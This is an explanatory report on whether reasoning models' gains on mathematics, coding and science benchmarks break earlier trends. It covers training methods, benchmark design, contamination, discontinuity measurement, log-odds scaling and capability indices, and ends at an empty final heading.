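# Reasoning-model gains on mathematics, coding and science benchmarks, measured against earlier trends

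## What are reasoning models, and what do these benchmarks test?

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. It and its successors scored far above earlier language models on mathematics, programming and science benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers or automatic checks. Scores on such tests had already been rising for years, so the size of the gains is hard to interpret without comparing it with the earlier pace.

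### How training produces a chain of reasoning

An ordinary language model learns to predict the next word in a text (Understanding AI, *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*). It can also write out its working, and since 2022 users have known that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question often improves the answer. But writing out steps is not enough to improve accuracy. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) reports that accuracy fell when the models of that year wrote a solution before the answer.

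Reinforcement learning changes which steps a model tends to write. OpenAI has described its method only in outline. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a full recipe, and DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, set it out step by step. The researchers took an existing language model, gave it a problem and sampled 16 attempts. A program graded each attempt by comparing the final answer with the known one or, for a coding problem, by running the code on test cases. The training algorithm then compared each attempt's reward *r* with the rewards of the whole group:

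*A* = (*r* − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Attempts with a positive *A* became more likely in future, and attempts with a negative *A* less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If all 16 fail, every attempt sits exactly at the mean and the problem teaches the model nothing. The method therefore needs problems that a program can check and that the model already solves now and then. (DeepSeek also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning in a marked place, which the example leaves out.)

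DeepSeek trained the first version of the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without examples of good reasoning. Its responses still grew longer during training, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model began checking earlier steps and starting again with a different approach. At one point, the word "wait" suddenly became common in its responses.

Generating all this text takes computing time for each question. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that switching on "extended thinking" in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its output 10 to 20 times longer. By contrast, Epoch AI thinks the early reasoning models took less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary models they were built from. If that is right, the gains came mainly from a new method and longer answers rather than from bigger training runs. That is some reason to look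 for a break in the trend, especially on tasks with answers a program can check.

### From o1-preview to GPT-5

- **12 September 2024:** OpenAI released o1-preview. The announcement, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), also gave scores for the full o1, which was still unfinished as a product.
- **5 December 2024:** The full o1 came out, along with a system card, the safety report in which OpenAI (2024) described its training in general terms.
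- **20 December 2024:** OpenAI announced o3 but opened it only to safety researchers.
- **16 April 2025:** o3 reached the public, together with a smaller model, o4-mini.
- **7 August 2025:** OpenAI released GPT-5, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes as a quick model, a reasoning model and a router that chooses between them.

By late 2026 much stronger models from several companies had overtaken all of these, and OpenAI had removed o3 from ChatGPT.

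OpenAI published scores for o1 almost three months before most people could use it, and for o3 almost four months before. Plotting those scores by announcement date gives a steeper trend than plotting them by release date. The early coding results for o3 also came from a checkpoint, a snapshot of the model taken before training had finished.

### A jump, or more of the same?

People who expect AI to advance smoothly and people who expect sudden jumps both cite these results. Goldman (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’* that the ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a benchmark of how well AI systems pick up new skills, called o3 a "step-function increase" in capabilities. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, told The Obsolete Newsletter that he had expected o3's result on one hard mathematics test to take more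 than a year. But OpenAI also published charts in which o1's accuracy climbs steadily as the company uses more computing power for training or answering. In its post on the release of o3, OpenAI (2025) called the new models a "step change" and also said that reinforcement learning followed the same trend of more compute and better performance as earlier GPT models. These claims are compatible, because accuracy can rise smoothly with computing power and still leap from one year to the next if a company finds a new way to use that power and quickly uses much more of it. The dispute is mostly about whether progress is smooth over time, and settling it requires working out how many years of progress at the earlier rate each gain is worth.

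### Five kinds of test

**Competition mathematics.** Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH in March 2021. It contains 12,500 problems from American high-school contests, 5,000 of them for testing, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. In one problem, the solver must count the different pairs of marbles Tom could pick from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow ones. The answer is seven. The model puts its final answer in a marked box, and a program compares it with the official answer, ignoring trivial differences such as 0.5 for 1/2. Hendrycks and colleagues also gave 20 of the problems to university students, who had an hour to work by hand. One student who disliked mathematics got 8 right. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 right and missed the other two because of arithmetic errors.

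The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is harder; its problems belong to the top difficulty level of MATH. Each exam has 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so grading is easy and guessing rarely works. The exam dates from 1983, and the organisers write new problems each year, so "AIME 2024" and "AIME 2025" are different tests. With so few problems, each is worth almost 7 percentage points, so small differences between models can easily be luck. Epoch AI uses a related test, OTIS Mock AIME, made of practice exams in the same style.

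**FrontierMath** is a benchmark that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024, after models had begun to approach the maximum scores on older tests. Mathematicians wrote several hundred new, unpublished problems for it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate problems, and Tier 4 as research-level. The same page discloses that OpenAI supports the project.

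Each FrontierMath problem has one definite answer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the prompt states what type of answer to give, and the model may run short Python programs, each for up to 30 seconds, before submitting its answer through a separate tool. Epoch AI issued a second version of the benchmark on 12 June 2026, after a review found errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and dropped 12, leaving 338, so scores from before and after that date come from noticeably different tests.

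FrontierMath, MATH and AIME score only the final answer, not the working. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) objects that a right answer can come from memory or a shortcut as well as from sound reasoning, although FrontierMath's designers tried to make its answers hard to guess. This matters less for measuring a trend, as long as shortcuts were equally available to earlier models.

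**Codeforces** is a website that has held live programming contests since 2010. Contestants solve each problem by writing a program that must give the right output on a set of tests, within limits on time and memory. They earn ratings on a scale like that of chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. OpenAI began publishing such ratings for its reasoning models in September 2024, but the models did not earn them in live contests. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a simulation built from top-division contests of December 2023 and 2024, with the full tests for each problem. In the September 2024 version, a model could submit up to ten solutions. These ratings depend on how well the simulation matches a real contest, and ratings from different simulations may not be comparable.

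**SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified.** SWE-bench, released in October 2023, is the closest of these benchmarks to ordinary work. Each task gives the model a real problem report from an open-source software project, along with the project's code. The model has to write a patch (a change to the code), and automatic tests check whether it fixes the problem. Some of the original tasks were unfair because the report left out something essential or the tests rejected correct solutions. In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human reviewers had checked.

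A SWE-bench score measures a model together with the software that lets it open and edit files. OpenAI had not trained o1-preview to edit files or run code, so the company ran it inside Agentless, the best open-source program for the purpose at the time, and gave each model five tries to produce a patch. OpenAI also used a smaller task set for o3 and GPT-5, 477 of the 500 tasks, because the other 23 would not run on its machines.

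**GPQA Diamond** is a selected part of GPQA, a 2023 benchmark of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, written at the level of someone with a PhD in the subject. Grading only requires comparing the chosen option with the answer key. A model that guesses at random will still get some questions right, so the baseline score is well above zero.

### One attempt or a thousand

The same model can get very different scores on the same test, depending on how many attempts it makes and how the final answer is chosen. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on AIME 2024 with one attempt at each. It solved 83% when the most common answer from 64 attempts counted, and 93% when a separately trained scoring function picked the best of 1,000 attempts.

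The first number is single-attempt accuracy, which papers often label pass@1. Testers usually estimate it by running the model several times on each problem and averaging the results, which can make the estimate precise while still scoring each attempt separately. The other two are many-attempt scores. They show what a model can reach with extra computing, which may be what a user with one valuable problem wants to know. But they compare poorly with the scores of older models that had one attempt each, because part of the difference comes from the voting or selection. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* uses a stricter measure than any of these, counting a question as solved only if the model gets it right in all four of four attempts.

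Tracing a trend also requires choosing which models to include. The usual choice is frontier models, which are those that scored higher on release than every earlier model on the same measure. This leaves out small and cheap models, which would lower the trend line because new ones keep appearing with scores that earlier models reached long before.

A trend can also flatten because scores are nearing the benchmark's ceiling, the highest score a faultless solver could get given the errors in the test. A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so close to the ceiling that it no longer separates models. OpenAI said in September 2024 that this had already happened to MATH. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) calls a benchmark saturated once any model reaches 80%. That rule is easy to apply but rather crude, because a test without errors still leaves plenty of room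 above 80%, which would be the ceiling only if a fifth of the answer key were wrong.

Contamination, by contrast, can raise scores. It occurs when test problems, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data, so a good score may partly reflect memory. MATH, AIME and SWE-bench are exposed to it because many MATH problems have long been on public websites, AIME problems circulate online soon after each exam, and the code behind SWE-bench is public. FrontierMath avoids the most obvious source of contamination by keeping its problems private. For Codeforces, OpenAI chose contests held after its training data ended, then searched that data for the test problems as a further check. Deveci and Ataman think it is generally unknown how much of the rise in scores to saturation comes from better models and how much from contamination.

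## How is a gain expressed in years of earlier progress?

If a benchmark score had been rising by 5 points a year and a new model adds 20, the gain equals four years of progress at the earlier rate. The hard part is estimating that rate. AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI is likely to develop, describes a procedure for this in *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. The group used it to look for sudden leaps in the history of ships, bridges, explosives and other technologies.

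### The AI Impacts method

1. Choose a metric and collect the best known value at each date.
2. For each new value, work out the past rate, meaning the average yearly progress up to the value just before it.
3. Divide the new gain by that rate, which gives years of earlier progress.
4. Subtract the years that actually passed since the last value.

In symbols:

years ahead = (new value − last value) / past rate − years elapsed

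In AI Impacts' example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five of those years have passed, so the development is a 95-year discontinuity.

Subtracting the time since the last advance prevents a long wait from being counted as a sudden jump. If nothing improves for a century and then a century's worth of progress arrives at once, the discontinuity is zero. It is also zero if an AI company releases nothing for a year and then releases a year's worth of improvement.

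The second step involves the most judgement. A researcher decides whether past progress looks linear or exponential and how far back the current trend goes. The rate of progress is then the average rate between the first and last points of that trend. AI Impacts prefers this to a fitted line, reasoning that the researcher has already picked a stretch where the average is a fair guide. A value can count as a discontinuity only if there are at least two earlier values, since a single point doesn't give a rate. When progress seems to have sped up, the researchers generally start a new trend only at the third point, so that one jump doesn't immediately change the expected rate.

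These choices can change the answer enormously. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) puts the steamship Great Eastern about 400 years ahead of its time in size if ships were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they were growing along a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards a vertical line.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "substantial" at ten years of earlier progress and "large" at a hundred. It also labels a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judged it to be a clear departure from an established trend. A point can be decades ahead of the best-guess trend line and still fail this test if the earlier data are too sparse or noisy for the line to be reliable.

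The group examined 38 trends and found 88 substantial discontinuities, 39 of them large. It judged only 20 of the 88 robust. Ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust. One was the development of nuclear weapons, which were about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in energy released per weight of explosive.

AI Impacts searched for trends that seemed likely to contain leaps, so its figures are closer to an upper limit than to a typical frequency. Reasoning models are open to a similar bias, because the benchmarks people remember are partly those on which companies had impressive results to announce. The forum post *A prior for technological discontinuities* tried to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Its author found "big" discontinuities in 12 and guessed that about four would qualify as large and robust. This sample is fairer,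 but the author judged the technologies mostly by reading encyclopedia entries. The author also objects that the "robust" label excludes real breaks with poor records, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press.

### A jump, a faster slope, or both

The same number of years can describe quite different events. Suppose a rating rises by 10 points a year and reaches 140 in year 4. A new kind of model arrives in year 5. The table shows three things that could happen next, with the years ahead of the earlier trend in brackets.

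| Year | Earlier trend, continued | Jump only | Slope change only | Jump and slope change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 180 (3) | 150 (0) | 180 (3) |
| 6 | 160 | 190 (3) | 180 (2) | 210 (5) |
| 7 | 170 | 200 (3) | 210 (4) | 240 (7) |
| 8 | 180 | 210 (3) | 240 (6) | 270 (9) |

After a pure jump, progress returns to 10 points a year and the lead stays at three years. After a slope change, progress runs at 30 points a year and the lead grows by two years every year, with or without a jump at the start. So "six years ahead" is hard to interpret without a date, because it could be a permanent lead or one measurement of a lead that is still growing.

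Statisticians have a standard model for this, called segmented regression, which van Leeuwen, Lugtig and Feskens (2024), in *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, applied to Dutch pupils' mathematics scores before and after the COVID school closures:

*Y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*t* + *b*₂*D* + *b*₃*tD* + error

Here *t* is the time since the break, and *D* is 0 before the break and 1 after it. The old slope is *b*₁, the jump is *b*₂ and the change in slope is *b*₃. The lead at time *t* after the break, in years of earlier progress, is (*b*₂ + *b*₃*t*) / *b*₁. For the last column of the table, that is (30 + 20*t*) / 10, or three years plus two more for each year after the break.

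The AI Impacts formula compares each value with the one just before it, so it detects jumps well but can almost entirely miss a change of slope. In the slope-only column, each yearly model after year 5 is two years ahead of the value expected from its predecessor. If models came out monthly, each would be only two months ahead, even though the slope would still have tripled. Something similar happened with land speed records. Progress went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, but AI Impacts found no ten-year discontinuity when it treated all the records as one linear trend. Superconductors had a jump and a change of slope together. A material discovered in 1987 worked at a temperature 140 years ahead of the earlier trend, and progress rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin per year.

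For reasoning models, then, it is safer to extend the earlier trend forward and compare later models with the extended line, as the table does. Separating a jump from a change in slope takes many data points. The minimum is two on each side of the break, but van Leeuwen and colleagues cite rules of thumb of six, eight or twelve. In their data, one group of pupils had only three test dates after the first closure. The basic model estimated a drop of about 7 points in this group's rate of learning, but adding a term that let learning slow with age changed the estimate to a rise of about 25.

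In their simulations, the chance of detecting a jump depended mostly on the number of pupils tested, whereas the chance of detecting a slope change depended on the number of test dates. If the same holds for benchmarks, adding questions helps to confirm a jump, but only more model releases can confirm a change of slope. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) has the same limitation. One of its models allows for both kinds of change by fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning systems, but one of its four measures had only about a year of earlier data, too little to rule out a break with much confidence.

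### Is ten years too high a bar?

AI Impacts designed its thresholds for technologies with decades or centuries of history, but AI benchmarks saturate much faster. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast with two of its benchmark developers, the host suggests that most benchmarks now saturate within months and very good ones within a year or two. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team, cites GPQA, which lasted about two years, as an unusually long-lived benchmark.

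In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language-model benchmarks and called one saturated when the scores of its top five models were too close to tell apart reliably. By this measure, 29 of the 60 were saturated, including 43% of those less than two years old. The measure can also count tests on which the leading models all do equally badly, so it somewhat overstates how many benchmarks leave little room for higher scores.

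A benchmark's short life limits how many years of earlier progress a gain on it can represent. If scores on a test have been rising by 20 percentage points a year and have reached 40%, even a perfect model can add only 60 points, or three years of earlier progress. (On the log-odds scale, which stretches out differences near the top, a model that scored 99% would gain about five years.) No model could be ten years ahead on this test, however capable it was, so a ten-year threshold would mostly pick out benchmarks on which earlier progress had been slow.

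A smaller lead can also be remarkable if the earlier trend was steady enough. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no ten-year discontinuity in the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018, but it did find a four-year one in 2008, which it called notable because progress was otherwise so regular. New hardware entered the ratings at the same time as a strong new program, so software probably accounts for only part of that jump. A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* argues that it is more useful to ask whether a change comes too fast for other people to react to. Three years of progress arriving at once is already a problem for a regulator who needs two years to write a rule.

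The main reason to keep the ten-year threshold is noise. Even with that threshold, AI Impacts judged 68 of its 88 discontinuities to be unclear departures from the trend, and a lower one would presumably admit many more. Short histories make the problem worse because the gain is divided by the past rate of progress, which is harder to estimate from few data points. If scores were really rising by 10 points a year but a few unlucky data points suggest 5, a 40-point gain would count as eight years of progress instead of four.

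The closest precedent is AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-labelling competition and helped set off the modern boom in deep learning. It mislabelled 16.4% of the images, while every team in the two previous years had mislabelled at least 25%. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, this put AlexNet 3, 4 or 6 years ahead of the earlier trend, depending on whether progress is measured by the error rate, its logarithm or its reciprocal. This may mean that the ten-year bar misses important events. It may also mean that a technology can matter a great deal without being far ahead of trend, and that two years of contest results were too few to show how far ahead AlexNet was.

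Ten years seems the wrong threshold for tests like these, and any other fixed number would have similar problems. The idea behind the "robust" label is much sounder. A two-year lead over a steady trend with many data points is decent evidence of a break, while a five-year lead over a line through two or three scattered points is weak evidence.

### How much history each test has

| Test | Start of the record | History by the end of 2023 | History by 12 September 2024 | Can it support a pre-2024 rate? |
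|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | March 2021 | 2 years 9 months | 3 years 6 months | Yes |
| AIME 2024 | Early 2024 | None | About 7 months | Only by testing older models later |
| FrontierMath | November 2024 | None | None | No |
| Codeforces, OpenAI's simulation | September 2024 | None | None | Only by borrowing ratings from other simulations |
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | Under 3 months | 11 months | No |
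| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | None | 1 month | No |
| GPQA Diamond | Late 2023 | A month or two | About 10 months | Weakly, by testing older models later |

Of these benchmarks, only MATH has a real record of its own before 2024. Researchers can extend the record for some of the others by running older models on them. Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* lists a score of 36% on GPQA Diamond, which came out months after the model. That moves the start of the record back to March 2023, but nine months is still a short baseline, and the score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

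Back-testing also depends on which old models researchers can still get results for. When Epoch AI compared GPT-5 with GPT-4, it could not get results from the original GPT-4 on several tests, so it used a June 2023 version for GPQA Diamond and the hardest MATH problems, and an April 2024 version for its practice AIME exams. Contamination can also make the gain look bigger in back-tests than it was, because it can help only models trained after the problems appeared. On a test as hard as FrontierMath, old models solve almost nothing, so their scores can't be used to estimate the rate of earlier progress.

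### One convention for every benchmark

Where the data allow, the comparisons below all use the same method. They include only frontier models, put percentage scores on the log-odds scale and leave ratings unchanged. Each comparison fits one line to models released up to the end of 2023 and another to models released up to the release of o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The slope of each line is an earlier rate of progress. Dividing a gain by each rate gives two estimates of the gain in years of earlier progress, and the report includes both.

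The baseline that stops in 2023 is meant to exclude the effects of whatever companies were already trying in the run-up to reasoning models. The longer one has more data and is closer to what a forecaster could have known the day before o1-preview came out. Both use a fitted line instead of AI Impacts' endpoint average, because with so few models, one unusual score at either end could change the average a lot. The two methods give the same rate when a benchmark has exactly two earlier models. With fewer than two, there is no earlier rate, so a gain on that benchmark can't be converted into years.

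## On what scale should scores be compared?

Dividing a gain by a yearly rate makes sense only if equal steps on the scale mean equal amounts of progress, which isn't true of percentage scores. Models that are far too weak for a benchmark and models that are slightly too weak both score about zero, while good and excellent models both score close to 100%. As Epoch AI points out, a test separates models well only in the middle of its range. Scores therefore tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models improve.

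The table shows an imaginary series of models whose ability rises by the same amount every year. A model with ability *x* gets a score of σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), the logistic function, which is an S-curve. A model with an ability of zero therefore gets half the questions right.

| Year | Ability | Score | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.0 | 0.2% | |
| 2 | −4.5 | 1.1% | 0.9 |
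| 3 | −3.0 | 4.7% | 3.6 |
| 4 | −1.5 | 18.2% | 13.5 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 50.0% | 31.8 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 81.8% | 31.8 |
| 7 | 3.0 | 95.3% | 13.5 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 98.9% | 3.6 |

Someone who saw only the scores would report stagnation, then a leap, then a plateau. Applying the AI Impacts formula to these percentages would lead to the same mistake. Scores rise by an average of 6 points a year up to year 4, so the formula would count the gain in year 5 as 5.3 years of earlier progress and put the model 4.3 years ahead of trend, even though its ability is exactly on trend.

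### An earlier false alarm

Something similar happened in a debate about model size. Researchers had reported that language models acquire some abilities suddenly as they get bigger. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the suddenness came mostly from how researchers scored the answers.

Many tests give no credit for a nearly correct answer. In an example from Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, a sum off by one digit scores the same as one off by a billion digits. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and the digits are independent, it gets all *L* digits right with probability *p*^*L*. For a ten-digit answer, raising *p* from 70% to 80% to 90% increases the score from 3% to 11% to 35%.

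Schaeffer and colleagues tested how the choice of metric affects apparent progress, using arithmetic problems and models from the GPT-3 family. When they counted only fully correct answers, ability seemed to appear abruptly as the models grew. The improvement was smooth when they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers. They also found that small models did better than chance once there were enough test questions to detect a low success rate. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities.

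A leap in scores can still be a real gain. Someone who needs the whole answer to be right benefits a great deal when accuracy goes from 3% to 35%. But AIME and FrontierMath also give credit only for a correct final answer, so steady improvement in the individual steps of a solution could make their scores rise sharply.

### Log-odds

The usual remedy is to convert each score into log-odds:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

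Here *p* is the share of questions the model gets right. A score of 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1, 88% becomes 2 and 95% becomes 3. Scores below 50% become negative, with 27% becoming −1. Each extra unit multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7. The conversion undoes the S-curve, so taking the log-odds of the scores in the table above gives the abilities in the column beside them.

On a log-odds scale, a rise from 45% to 55% is a gain of 0.4 units, while a rise from 89% to 99% is a gain of 2.5. The second gain is larger because a model that goes from 89% to 99% has eliminated ten of every eleven errors.

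The stretching also magnifies noise. In an example from *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would fix a model's position on Epoch AI's combined index of model ability to within about 0.75 points, but a score of 95% only to within about 4. The calculation probably exaggerates the contrast, because it assumes scores are equally noisy everywhere, when in practice they vary less near 0% and 100%.

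### Guessing and faulty questions

Plain log-odds assume that scores can run from 0% to 100%, but guessing raises the bottom of that range and faulty questions lower the top. The correction is

*p*′ = (*p* − *g*) / (*c* − *g*)

where *g* is the score from guessing and *c* is the ceiling. The corrected score *p*′ runs from 0 at the guessing level to 1 at the ceiling, and then goes into the log-odds formula in place of *p*.

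Suppose successive models score 50%, 78% and 88% on a four-choice test. The last column shows how large the later gain is compared with the earlier one.

| Scale | 50% becomes | 78% becomes | 88% becomes | Gain from 50% to 78% | Gain from 78% to 88% | Later gain ÷ earlier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 50 | 78 | 88 | 28 | 10 | 0.36 |
| Log-odds, no correction | 0.00 | 1.27 | 1.99 | 1.27 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
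| Log-odds, 25% guessing floor | −0.69 | 0.88 | 1.66 | 1.57 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Log-odds, 25% floor and 95% ceiling | −0.59 | 1.14 | 2.20 | 1.72 | 1.06 | 0.61 |

The guessing correction mainly enlarges the earlier gain, because a score of 50% is only a third of the way from guessing to perfection. The ceiling correction mainly enlarges the later gain, because 88% is close to the 95% limit. If the rise from 50% to 78% took a year, the last column shows how many years of progress at that rate the later gain represents, from about four months to more than seven. A ceiling of 90% would make the two gains equal, so a modest disagreement about how many GPQA Diamond questions are faulty can matter more than the choice between percentages and log-odds.

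Correcting for guessing makes scores near the guessing level sensitive to luck too. GPT-4's 36% on GPQA Diamond becomes 15%. If luck had shifted the raw score by up to four points either way, the corrected log-odds would be anywhere from −2.3 to −1.4, enough to noticeably tilt a trend line that starts there.

Epoch AI applies both corrections when it combines benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, 43% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 of the original FrontierMath had errors, so the ceiling is 57% and a raw score of 40% becomes 70%. This assumes that no model can get a faulty problem right, but a model that made the same mistake as the problem's author would still earn the point, so the real ceiling may be a little higher.

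### Joining different tests

Log-odds work for one benchmark at a time. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted it to AI models, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same equation:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests of equal difficulty, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles). A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, where the slope is steeper. The same gain in capability would therefore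 look much larger on ARC-AGI.

Taking the log-odds of both sides gives

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α(*C* − *D*)

On any single benchmark, the steepness α and difficulty *D* are fixed, so log-odds rise linearly with capability. A gain measured in years of earlier progress is then the same whatever the values of α and *D*. *D* cancels when one score is subtracted from another, and α cancels because it multiplies both the gain and the earlier rate. This is the best argument for using log-odds on individual benchmarks, since the comparison doesn't require knowing how hard or steep a test is, provided its curve is logistic.

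Across many benchmarks, researchers have to estimate *C*, *D* and α together. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible pairings. Their program started with the same guess for every model and adjusted all the values until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. It used no release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

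Models that take more than one test make it possible to place all the models and tests on one scale. Suppose model X gets 50% on an easy test and model Y gets 88%. Y also takes a hard test and gets 27%, while model Z takes only the hard test and gets 73%. If both slopes are 1, Y is 2 units above X, the hard test is 1 unit above Y, and Z is 1 unit above the hard test. Z is therefore 4 units more capable than X, although they never took the same test. In practice the slopes are also unknown, so the tests need several models in common, and Ho and colleagues left out any model with three or fewer scores.

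The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65. For the published index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A gain measured in years of earlier progress is the same on both scales, because it is a ratio of two differences, but a statement like "GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet" is meaningless.

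### Ratings and task lengths

Elo-type ratings, such as those on Codeforces, depend on results against opponents instead of a share of questions. If *R* is a player's rating, the chance that A beats B is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

A lead of 100 rating points means a 64% chance of winning, for beginners and masters alike, and a lead of 400 means odds of ten to one. The chance of winning is again a logistic function, here of the lead, with about 174 rating points to each unit of log-odds. Ratings have no upper limit and already spread out differences at the extremes, so converting them to log-odds would be a mistake.

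METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures task length instead. Its time horizon, the subject of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. If *h* is the horizon and *t* is how long a task takes people, then

chance of success = σ(α(log *h* − log *t*))

This is the ECI equation with log *h* as capability and log *t* as difficulty, except that METR measures difficulty directly by timing people. Hours also have a true zero, so it makes sense to call one horizon twice as long as another.

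Whether progress looks steady still depends on using a logarithmic scale. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, points out that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, this upgrade was a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. On a logarithmic scale, it was 1.3 doublings, compared with about eight to get from one minute to 293. The logarithmic scale is much closer to what most people mean by progress, but that is a judgement about meaning, which METR's data can't settle.

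### Lewis's objection

Lewis argues that no available scale measures AI capability in equal steps. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but it doesn't follow that she is 50% better. Scores that rise with ability are enough to rank people, but measuring the size of a gap requires a nearly exact relationship between score and ability, which nobody has established for AI.

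Item response theory doesn't solve this problem, because the assumed S-curve determines how much each gain in score counts. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and the two versions explained the scores about equally well (86.4% of the variation for the S-curve and 86.8% for the line). But the gain from 78% to 88% is worth 0.57 times the gain from 50% to 78% on the S-curve, and 0.36 times on the line. The method also assumes that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, which Lewis finds doubtful. Even if all the assumptions held, the index would measure the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, which may have no simple relation to general capability.

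Epoch AI is more optimistic and describes the index as linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. But Ho and colleagues found a gap of about 0.6 units between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and about 1 unit between GPT-4 and GPT-5, even though many people found the earlier jump more impressive. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later jump feel smaller, or that sparse early data distorted the estimate. Lewis thinks the sizes of the gaps mostly reflect the method's assumptions.

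The objection matters most for measures that seem to confirm one another. Both ECI and METR's time horizon show faster progress from about 2024, and Lewis suggests that the same artefact could explain both. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do well. After adding them, a scale meant to measure general ability may partly measure reasoning instead. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones.

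METR's tasks also come from different collections. About a quarter are very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer tasks that require many correct steps in a row. Small improvements at each step add up over a long task, as they do in a ten-digit sum, so longer tasks may separate models more sharply. Progress speeds up at roughly the point where models have finished the short tasks. When Lewis changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes, the model's time horizon fell by about 25%. This is an odd result for a measure of ability, and it suggests that one curve doesn't fit both kinds of task.

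The case is stronger for the time horizon than for ECI. ECI gives each benchmark its own slope, so steeper tests alone shouldn't make progress look faster. For ECI to exaggerate progress, the new tests would also have to measure a different mix of skills or have curves of a different shape. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive and acknowledges that it also fits a real acceleration that ECI measured correctly. But the two measures shouldn't count as independent confirmations, because their results may have a shared cause. Lizka Vaintrob (2026) similarly argues in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that twenty benchmarks with the same trend may amount to only about three data points.

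### What survives a change of scale

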